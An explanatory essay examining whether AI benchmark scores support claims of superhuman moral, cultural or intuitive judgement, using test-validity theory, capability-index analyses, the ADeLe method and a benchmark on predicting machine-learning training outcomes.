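# Do benchmark gains show superhuman intuition, cultural competence or moral reasoning in AI?

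## What is claimed and what a test score can show

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On many benchmarks, the best models now score higher than the people who took the same test. Some researchers conclude from this that the models also judge better than people in matters that seemed to depend on human experience, such as sensing which line of research will work, responding well to someone from another culture, or deciding what is right.

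Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, states the moral version of this view very strongly. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". He argues that a person can take in only so many books and social experiences, whereas a model "basically knows the Internet". He adds that chatbots' lack of self-consciousness, emotion and intention has not kept them from giving reasonable answers to ethical problems. He could also cite two studies in which raters judged a model's moral advice to be as good as, or better than, a newspaper ethicist's. He was speaking when GPT-4o was the newest model behind ChatGPT. Models have become much stronger since, so a useful objection must apply to stronger models too.

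In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes a headline in the journal Nature about the 2024 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. She argues that a model can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability, such as "reading comprehension", without beating them at the ability itself. The name describes what the test's makers hoped to measure, and Mitchell gives four reasons the test may not measure it. The test questions may have been in the training data. The model may rely on patterns from very similar questions. It may use a shortcut, an accidental feature that correlates with the right answer, like the image classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of skin cancer. And a model's high score may not correlate with good performance in the real world the way a person's does.

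Mitchell was writing about reading and image recognition. Her argument implies that anyone who infers an ability from a score has to justify the inference, but it does not show that models are worse than people at anything. In a later essay, The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she adds that tests made for people rest on unstated assumptions about the test-taker, such as that they have not memorised large parts of the internet. This complicates Hagendorff's argument, because the vast reading that he gives as the source of the models' moral skill also makes their scores on human tests hard to interpret.

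### What the tests are supposed to measure

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. The professional standards for American testing, quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, define validity in terms of how scores are interpreted and used. So the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. For example, a written driving test is decent evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park.

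Intuition, cultural competence and moral reasoning are harder to define than knowledge of traffic rules. Intuition is judgement from experience that does not depend on explicit step-by-step reasoning. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such judgement should be trusted. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had run experiments in which professionals' hunches went wrong. They nonetheless agreed on Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up a memory that provides the answer.

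Two conditions follow from that account. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, which takes practice and good feedback. Nurses who sense that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it meet both conditions. Someone picking stocks fails on the first, since any public information that predicted a share price would already be in the price. Confidence does not tell the good cases from the bad ones, as Kahneman and Klein stress, because a hunch with nothing behind it can feel just as compelling as a skilled one. (The match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right is called calibration.)

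Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, but their conditions are also a useful check on the argument from exposure. A language model gets an enormous amount of feedback in training, mostly on which word came next in a text and partly on which of several replies a human worker preferred. This trains the model to predict what people write and approve of. Whether it also trains the model to tell right from wrong depends on how closely people's approval matches what is right, which we can't learn from the size of the training set. People are not obviously better trained, since they also get little clear feedback on their moral decisions.

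Cultural competence means recognising which cultural norms matter to the people involved and responding suitably. It takes more than knowing facts about a culture, since someone can know the rules of a Japanese tea ceremony and still misjudge a grieving colleague from Osaka. Moral reasoning means identifying the morally relevant facts, working out which considerations they raise, weighing those considerations, and reaching a recommendation that fits. Some accounts require more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as human, notes that theories of human moral judgement usually include emotion, bodily experience, social learning and participation in a community's norms.

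Intuition, cultural competence and moral reasoning have no agreed answer key. In arithmetic, anyone who doubts that 17 times 24 is 408 can check it by a method that everyone accepts. An intuitive judgement can sometimes be checked too, for example by running an experiment, but there is no agreed way to tell whether it came from recognition, calculation or luck. The suitable response in a cultural situation depends on who is involved, and members of one culture disagree among themselves. Moral dilemmas typically have no plain right and wrong answers, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in Scientific American. Test makers therefore have to build a key, usually from a survey, expert opinion or a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for scoring an open-ended answer).

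### From one answer to an ability

The standard method for checking whether a score supports a conclusion comes from educational testing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats interpreting a score as making an argument. The person making the claim writes down every inference between the test-taker's answers and the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each, and then checks them one at a time. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this to machine learning with the schema M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They borrow Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge with several spans, in which the conclusion can fail if one inference fails, even if the others hold.

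Basing a claim about judgement on test answers takes four inferences: from the answers to a score, from the score to all tasks of that kind, from those tasks to real settings, and from there to an underlying ability. Kane groups the last two together, but notes that the third rests mostly on data and the fourth mostly on conceptual argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate them because the third concerns performance on other benchmarks, while the fourth concerns the underlying task itself.

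An invented test question shows what each step involves. *Ana learns that a close colleague has been claiming expenses he never had. He asks her to keep quiet. Is it wrong for Ana to keep quiet?* The test makers ask 200 people, 140 answer yes, and "yes" is recorded as the correct answer. A model also answers yes and scores a point.

A point on the test is meaningful only if the answer key is sound and the scoring rule captures what matters. Here 60 out of 200 people gave the "wrong" answer, and nothing in the procedure shows that they were mistaken. Suppose a model replies that Ana should first give her colleague a chance to own up, and that it would be wrong to keep quiet if he refuses. Many people would call that the better answer, but a rule that accepts only "yes" or "no" gives it no credit. The test makers could allow free answers and score them against a rubric, but the scores would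 then reflect the scorers' own leanings, whether the scorers are people or a model judge (a language model that scores other models' answers).

**From the score to all tasks of that kind.** Suppose the test has 50 questions like the one about Ana and the model gets 42 right. Its score is 0.84, the average (1/n) Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is used to estimate E[s], the expected value over all the questions of this kind that the makers could have asked. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this estimate: the test questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population of questions, and there are enough of them.

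Each can fail. With 50 questions, a score of 84% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points. If the makers took all their dilemmas from one American advice forum, the score covers only the sort of dilemmas people post there. If the training data included Ana's story, or a near copy with the usual verdict, the model may be recalling the answer. Mitchell cites a programming case in which GPT-4 did very well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Rewording the question is an easy check. A model that answers yes when asked whether it is wrong for Ana to keep quiet should answer no when asked whether keeping quiet is acceptable.

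**Tasks to real settings.** Extrapolation means inferring from a test score how a system will do on tasks or in settings that nobody tested. A real person in Ana's position might write four paragraphs rather than ask a yes-or-no question, leave out that the colleague covered for her last year, and plainly hope to hear that she can let it go. She may not even see it as a moral question. A model that does well on the yes-or-no version may or may not handle all of this, and we can only find out with evidence from messier cases.

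The best-studied case of this step is ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. When researchers built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how well a model will do in absolute terms. Mitchell is more critical of benchmarks, writing that their results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. The stable ranking gives less support to claims that a model is "superhuman", because it included only models and doesn't show whether people would keep their place relative to them when the questions change.

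Mitchell also argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, while AI systems have "jagged" abilities and can be excellent at one problem but poor at a similar one. This is partly right, but Kahneman and Klein consider "fractionated" expertise normal among professionals. An auditor, for example, may be an expert on accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Human test scores are therefore also an imperfect guide to performance on other tasks. But people have long experience of which gaps to expect in each other, and much less experience with AI models, which developers replace every few months.

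If the model also does well with real Anas, it may be because it takes account of the deception, the harm to the employer and the pull of loyalty, or because stories about false claims and silence nearly always end with the same verdict in its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. This problem is the reason for distinguishing moral performance, giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant reasons. Asking the model to explain its verdict is of limited help because, as *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cautions, a model can produce an explanation that resembles reasoning without having reasoned that way. A better test is to vary the morally relevant facts and, separately, the irrelevant ones. The verdict should change if the colleague did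 have the expenses, but not if only his name is different.

Part of the dispute at this last step is about what "moral competence" means. If it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes, and no test score could show otherwise. If it requires only that the right considerations determine the answer, experiments can provide evidence of whether models have it. A company choosing a model for an advice line needs only the first three steps, but Hagendorff's claim about an ability needs all four.

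### Superhuman compared with whom

A human baseline consists of the people whose test results serve as the comparison and the conditions under which they took the test. "Superhuman" means scoring above a stated human baseline on a stated test, and any wider meaning needs an argument. Hagendorff uses "an average human" as his baseline and says that language models are far better at moral reasoning.

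Extending the example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the model still scores 42 on the 50 questions, and on each question 70% of the 200 people give the answer that becomes the key. Suppose also that nobody is better at the test than anyone else, so chance determines who agrees with the majority on each question.

| Comparator | Expected score out of 50 | The model's 42 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
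| Average participant | 35 | well above |
| Best of the 200 participants | about 43 | slightly below |
| Majority vote of nine participants | about 45 | below |
| Majority vote of all 200 | 50, because it is the key | below |
| Professional ethicist | depends on how often the ethicist agrees with the majority | unknown |

Whether a score of 42 is superhuman depends on which row it is compared with. The best participant in this example is just lucky, which is a reason to distrust comparisons with a top scorer on a short test. The vote of nine does well because individual deviations cancel out. A system that had learned only what most people say would score 50 out of 50 and beat every individual, even though it is better only at predicting the majority. Tests of how well models predict social norms work in much this way. Predicting the majority is a valuable skill for some purposes, but it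 is different from moral reasoning.

The ethicist's row is a problem because the answer key would count every disagreement with the majority as an error, and a philosopher who has thought about loyalty and fraud for years may disagree for good reasons. Marcus makes the same objection to studies in which online raters judge moral advice. He sees no reason to think the average verdict of people reading quickly is more reliable than that of an ethicist who has thought at length. Researchers can also judge experts by a stricter standard than comparison with other people. Kahneman and Klein describe one research tradition that measures professionals against the best of their peers, and another that measures them against a statistical model making the best use of the same information, which can outperform even a clinician who does better than every novice.

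A more general problem with using human answers as the key is that it assumes from the start that people are better than any model trained on those answers, as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out. The paper proposes estimating how people and models would each score against a true answer that no one observes. Under its assumptions, several language models of the time were very probably superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of benchmarks for language understanding, found so many flaws that favour the systems or make the comparison unfair that it concluded there was no real evidence of superhuman performance. It added that without proper tests, nobody could claim that people were still ahead either. Both papers assessed systems that are now old. The idea of an unobserved true answer is also easier to accept for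 a mislabelled sentence than for Ana's case, where philosophers disagree about whether a true answer exists.

Better reporting would at least make clear which comparison a claim rests on, since a "human" score could come from an online worker with two minutes per dilemma or an ethicist with a week. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark's developers report human performance and explain how they obtained it. It also covers whether the people were an average or an expert group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, also calls for a measure of statistical uncertainty for the human result and an account of any important differences between the human and AI tests.

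### How well existing benchmarks support the steps

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how benchmark makers handle these matters. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the ones that clearly did not qualify, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article, covering what it set out to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what it concluded.

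To score answers, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with a fixed answer. Model judges scored some of the answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and human raters did so in 13.0%. Exact matching works well for arithmetic but is poorly suited to the example of Ana. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which help show whether a difference in scores would hold on other tasks of the same kind. Most published differences between systems therefore came without any indication of whether chance could explain them.

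The benchmarks also offered little support for the further steps. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. A human baseline was included in 32.4%, so "superhuman" has no stated meaning for about two thirds of them. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure, but reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

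These numbers are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the articles, and their agreement on those was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review, and only a small part of the benchmarks it covers test moral or cultural judgement. There is no obvious reason to expect those tests to do better than the rest, since the concepts they try to measure are among the most contested. Bean and colleagues note that in tests for bias, ideas of harm vary between cultures and societies, and they advise test makers to report the spread of raters' answers as well as the average.

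The eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues follow Kane's steps fairly closely. They ask test makers to define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, sample tasks that represent it, be open about the limits of reused data, guard against leaked questions, use statistics, study the errors, and argue for the validity of the result. As an example, they examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably inflated scores over time. They are more cautious about reading the scores as a measure of logical reasoning, even though everyone accepts the benchmark's answer key.

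## Predicting an ability from scores on other tests

Some people argue that AI has superhuman judgement without citing any test of judgement. They point to scores in mathematics, programming and science, which have risen fast, and conclude that abilities nobody has tested must have risen too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports an index score of 167 for OpenAI's model of that name, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

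### One factor behind many scores

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The best evidence that they do is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a statistical analysis of the scores behind the index. It uses principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on.

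The first component captured about half of the variance in the scores. Its weights were all positive and similar in size (0.19 to 0.30 for the twelve tests that carried most of the weight), so it works as a measure of general capability. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of long computer tasks and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

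Half the variance is a lot for one component to explain, but a model's score on a particular test can still differ considerably from what that component predicts. If the general component explains half of a test's variance, the test correlates with it at about 0.7. Two such tests with nothing else in common would correlate with each other at only about 0.5. The table also had gaps, because no model had taken every test. Epoch AI filled them with scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look more consistent than they are.

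Whether scores on other tests predict an untested ability depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving a model at one thing improves it at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world an ability that nobody tests or trains for might not improve. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics.

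Model size may also explain the common factor. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of text puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzle sets shared. Models with more parameters (adjustable values) tended to score higher on this factor, although size explained slightly less than half of the differences between models. Kearns concluded that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. When the analysis used rescaled scores and included size as a variable, two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%) replaced the dominant factor.

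That conclusion is too strong. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, almost the same three factors appeared, so the rescaling may be what broke up the dominant factor. Ability estimates also predicted scores on held-out puzzles much better than size alone did. The average squared error was 1.156 for the three-factor method and 3.561 for size alone. A more cautious conclusion is that the number of factors depends on the analyst's choices and on which models are in the sample. One earlier study had found three factors and another only one.

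The choice of tests also matters. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Among the 15 most popular, mathematics accounted for 41.7% of the mentions. Reasoning and knowledge in other fields came next with 25.0%, and every test in that group also covered mathematics. That last count is generous, since it treats GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, as partly a mathematics test. But Baack and colleagues also found that benchmarks presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning mostly drew on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

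Their survey covered announcements but not model cards, the technical documents in which developers say more about safety. It therefore shows which scores developers advertise when they release a model, not everything they test. The tests with the most weight in Epoch AI's general component cover similar subjects, mainly science, mathematics and programming, with a few puzzles and games. None of them measures moral or cultural judgement. Researchers would have to measure those abilities and see how they correlate with the other scores before extending the general factor to them.

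### What a correlation of 0.8 would show

Suppose someone has done this and found that scores on a mathematics test and on a set of moral dilemmas correlate at 0.8 across models. That is higher than the 0.5 in the rough calculation above. Let *z* be a model's distance from the average model, in standard deviations, and *r* the correlation. The best linear prediction is then

z(dilemmas) = r × z(mathematics), with a residual spread of √(1 − r²).

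With r = 0.8, the two tests share 64% of their variance (r² = 0.64). A model one standard deviation above average in mathematics is expected to score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the dilemmas, with a residual standard deviation of 0.6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of such models will score between about −0.4 and 2.0 on the dilemmas, and roughly one in eleven will score below average. Predictions do miss in this way, and GPT-6 Astra itself scores low on questions about model architecture, which the next section covers.

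The prediction is also weaker among the best models, which are the ones the argument is about. Suppose the mathematics scores of a group of strong models vary half as much as those of the whole sample. With the same slope and residual spread, the correlation falls from 0.8 in the whole sample to about 0.55 in the group. The data also do not show that the line continues for a new model stronger than any in the sample.

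None of this shows how the model compares with people. Suppose the average model scores 50 on the dilemmas and the standard deviation is 10, so that our model's expected score is 58. That is well ahead of people if they average 45, but far behind if they average 75. The correlation is 0.8 either way because it is calculated without human scores, and even a perfect correlation would only rank the models against each other.

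The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to place groups of people on a scale closely related to Epoch AI's index, treating each group as if it were another model. On technical and scientific tests the results looked sensible, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts in the relevant field at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. But the lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get this order. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts.

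This happened because the average people's scores came mostly from common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for models, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Most groups also had only two to four scores, which made the problem worse. When the lab filled the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, but the average person still ranked higher than seemed plausible. So a model's position relative to people depends on the kind of task, and a ranking based on science questions can't be used to predict how well a model would deal with a grieving colleague.

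The correlation doesn't show that the second test is valid either. Suppose the dilemmas are long and confusingly worded, and most wrong answers come from misreading them. Models that are good at mathematics are usually good at reading too, so the correlation could easily be 0.8. Mathematics scores would then predict scores on the dilemmas well, but the dilemma scores would be very weak evidence of moral judgement.

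### Whether ethics tests measure something separate

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends applying a standard psychological approach to this problem to language models. A nomological network describes how an ability should relate to the tasks that require it and to other abilities. Test makers first set out these relationships, then build a test for each task, run many models on all the tests, and check whether the correlations match their predictions. Scores should correlate between tests of related abilities but not between tests of unrelated ones. Freiesleben thinks Kane's method, which lists the inferences between an answer and a conclusion, helps less with defining the ability.

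Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example. In people, it should correlate with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and be independent of emotional intelligence. If models' scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence were closely correlated, either the tests would be faulty or the two abilities would be related differently in models than in people. No statistical rule determines which explanation is correct. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature, but he accepts that a theory of human abilities may need revising before it fits machines.

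The argument from general capability depends on a high correlation between scores on moral tests and mathematics tests, since without one the mathematics scores would not predict the moral ones. But if moral judgement is partly separate from mathematical skill, as most people assume it is in humans, a very high correlation is a reason to suspect that the moral test measures something other than moral judgement.

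In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues reported that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks, a category that includes ethics tests, closely followed a general capability score. A developer could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. In a much broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept they were meant to measure, and compared the models' rankings across benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems.

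Ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Desai and colleagues confirmed this using answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared two statistical models: one gave each AI system a single underlying ability, and the other gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then measured how much better the second model predicted answers that had not been used to fit it. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), the average gain was 0.012, both when an ethics benchmark was paired with a capability benchmark and when two capability benchmarks were paired. Statistically, the ethics questions were much like additional questions about knowledge and reasoning.

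The method can detect aspects of behaviour that do not rise with everything else. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did better on the first kind tended to do worse on the second. Treating these as two separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts.

BBQ, one of the bias tests, shows how a benchmark can measure the wrong thing. A model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly, and BBQ's accuracy score counts both as the same mistake. Models' rankings on that score were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Ana's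 case could have the same problem if the answer depended on noticing a detail in the story.

The ethics result could also mean that moral judgement depends on general capability, since a model that misunderstands a situation will judge it badly. Correlations can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that ethics tests mostly measure reading and knowledge, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing the concepts. They lean towards the second explanation for some of the benchmarks. Their results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so weak early systems do not explain them.

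Correlations between tests may also reflect how answers are scored. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Tests scored by a model judge formed a group of their own. Scores on two moral tests might therefore correlate because the same sort of judge scored both, and scores on a moral test might correlate with those on a science test because both are multiple-choice.

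### Predicting from the demands of a task

A newer method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses what each question requires instead of correlations between benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and Nature published the study in April 2026. The method has four steps.

1. **Define the scales.** There are 18, each running from level 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. A written rubric describes each level with examples.
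2. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.
3. **Build an ability profile.** The model under study answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers take only questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot the success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.
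4. **Predict new results.** A simple program learns from the ratings and the model's past results how likely the model is to answer a new question correctly.

The third step corrects for the fact that an ordinary score depends on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama got 62% of the selected science questions right. If the researchers had added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3. The profile also helps explain why a model fails a question. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its high third ability doesn't make up for that.

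Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 language models. On familiar kinds of question, ADeLe distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and its probabilities were much better calibrated. On new tasks and new benchmarks, it was substantially better than the best alternative. These results support using it to predict performance on untested tasks, provided that the scales cover what those tasks require. ADeLe also helps explain why studies have disagreed about whether models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), those studies used tests that demanded very different levels of reasoning.

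Coverage of the abilities in question here is thin. One scale covers social understanding, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. A classic puzzle about a girl who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble might rate level 4 on it. By this scale, most of the benchmarks required no social understanding, and few questions required much. Another scale covers everyday knowledge that most people in a given society pick up, which is relevant only to the factual part of cultural competence. No scale covers moral judgement. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe the study as purely about capabilities and leave an extension to safety for later work.

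One result from Zhou and colleagues does favour the argument from general progress. Models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering were better at reasoning, as expected, but also at social understanding. Gains can therefore spread beyond mathematics and programming. Because so few questions made high social demands, this is better evidence that gains extend to simple puzzles about other people's beliefs than that they extend to the situations people bring to an adviser.

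Adding a moral scale to ADeLe would require an answer key as well as a nineteenth rubric, because ADeLe predicts whether an answer will be marked correct. For Ana's case, it could learn to predict whether a model will agree with the 70% who said yes, but every doubt about using their answer as the key would also apply to ADeLe's predictions.

ADeLe's levels also don't show how a model compares with people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) set out to add this comparison in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They define a question's level as L = −log_B(p), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and *B* is a base they estimate for each scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. "Human level" then refers to a stated share of humanity instead of whichever students or online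 workers took the test.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world, so a language model estimates *p*. It receives the question, the success rate in a known group (such as pupils who took an international school test), and a description of how that group differs from the world population in age, schooling and other respects. Romero and colleagues checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups, and the best versions made small errors. That check did not cover the much larger step from a sample of pupils to all of humanity. On the resulting scales, current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

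The human data come from school and reasoning tests, where a rare correct answer is a sign that the question is hard. In a moral case, the rarity of an answer doesn't show this. If the answer key for Ana's case were the opinion of one person in a hundred, the formula would put the question at level 2 and rate a model that agreed as highly able, whether that person had seen something the other 99 had missed or was wrong.

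## Predicting which machine-learning experiment will work

Machine-learning research is a good place to test claims about superhuman intuition, because experiments can check predictions without relying on anyone's opinion. If someone predicts that one way of training a neural network will beat another, running both shows whether the prediction was right. Researchers make such predictions all the time, often without a full argument, because they can't test every idea.

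### Choosing among three training recipes

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 500 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a small artificial dataset and three recipes for training a network on it. A recipe specifies the architecture (the layout of the network, such as the number and width of its layers), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The test-taker reads the code and predicts which recipe will have the lowest error on new data, without running anything.

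Because the data are artificial, a model can't have read about results on them. To find each answer, Ren and colleagues ran each recipe ten times with different random seeds, which change the network's starting point and the examples it sees at each step. They kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of both rivals. This makes the answer key very reliable, but it also removes every question with close results. The networks are also small and train for at most 2,048 steps.

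OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered about 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions. They averaged 51%, and the best got 66%.

| Test-taker | Optimizer only (%) | Both vary (%) | Architecture only (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 85 | 58 | 76.4 |
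| Claude Opus 5 | 86 | 81 | 61 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84 | 77 | 38 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 58 | 52 | 60.2 |
| Best researcher (50 questions) | 75 | 58 | 64 | 66.0 |

The overall scores hide a large difference between types of question. The leading models are very good when only the optimizer varies and much weaker when only the architecture does. GPT-6 Astra got 38% of the architecture questions right, despite its high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the far older GPT-4o got 52%. Astra's results in mathematics and programming would have been a very poor guide to its judgement of architectures.

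With three choices, part of every score comes from lucky guesses. Ren and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a test-taker knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses evenly among the *k* choices on the rest:

acc(k) = a + (1 − a)/k, which gives a = (k × acc − 1)/(k − 1).

A score of 76% with three choices then means *a* = 0.64. The best researcher's 66% gives 0.49, the average researcher's 51% gives 0.27, and Astra's 38% on the 170 architecture questions gives 0.07. The 95% interval for that last score runs from about 31% to 46%, so Astra may have done no better than guessing on them.

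The formula fitted well when Ren and colleagues tested four of the models on versions of the questions with two, three, five and ten choices. It predicts that a model scoring 76% with three choices would score about 68% with ten. But a test-taker can also follow a rule of thumb that is sometimes misleading, which is neither knowing the answer nor guessing evenly among the choices, so *a* is not literally the share of answers a model knows.

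### How strong the human comparison is

The best researcher got 33 of 50 questions right, or 66%. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 52% to 78%, which includes the leading models' 76%. The researchers' questions were also somewhat harder, with architecture questions making up 44% of them, against 34% of the full benchmark. Reweighting the models' scores to match the researchers' mix lowers both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to about 74%.

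The best of ten scores also partly reflects luck. If all ten researchers had the same true ability of 51%, chance alone would lift the top score to about 62%. Two researchers reached 66%, which would happen only about one time in forty if all ten were equally good, so some of the difference in scores probably reflects ability. Ren and colleagues would have to test the top scorers on new questions to find out how much.

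A gap of more than 20 points is too large to be due to chance. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the leading models beat the average of these ten researchers, but it doesn't establish that they beat the best of the ten.

Ren and colleagues also describe the models as below human level on architecture, comparing Astra's 38% with 65% for the best researcher. That researcher answered 14 of 22 questions correctly (64%, with an interval from about 43% to 80%). Astra is probably worse than this person, but Claude Opus 5 got 61%, and 22 questions are too few to distinguish that from 64%. The comparison supports the claim for one weak model against one selected researcher, but not for models in general.

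### What the models respond to

The best recipe should depend on the data, so Ren and colleagues tested whether the models' answers do too. They built 52 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair list the same three recipes, but they use different datasets, and a different recipe wins on each. A model that ignores the dataset will give the same answer to both questions and score at most 50%. Four models scored between 46% and 50%, and changed their answer on only 6% to 23% of the pairs. On questions where the same recipe won on both datasets, models scored 81% to 95%.

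Another test used 25 new pairs and more models. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe on both sides of every pair. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 52%, but got both sides right in only 12% of the pairs, about what random guessing would give. Ren and colleagues say human researchers also understand too little about data, but they report results on the swapped questions only for models.

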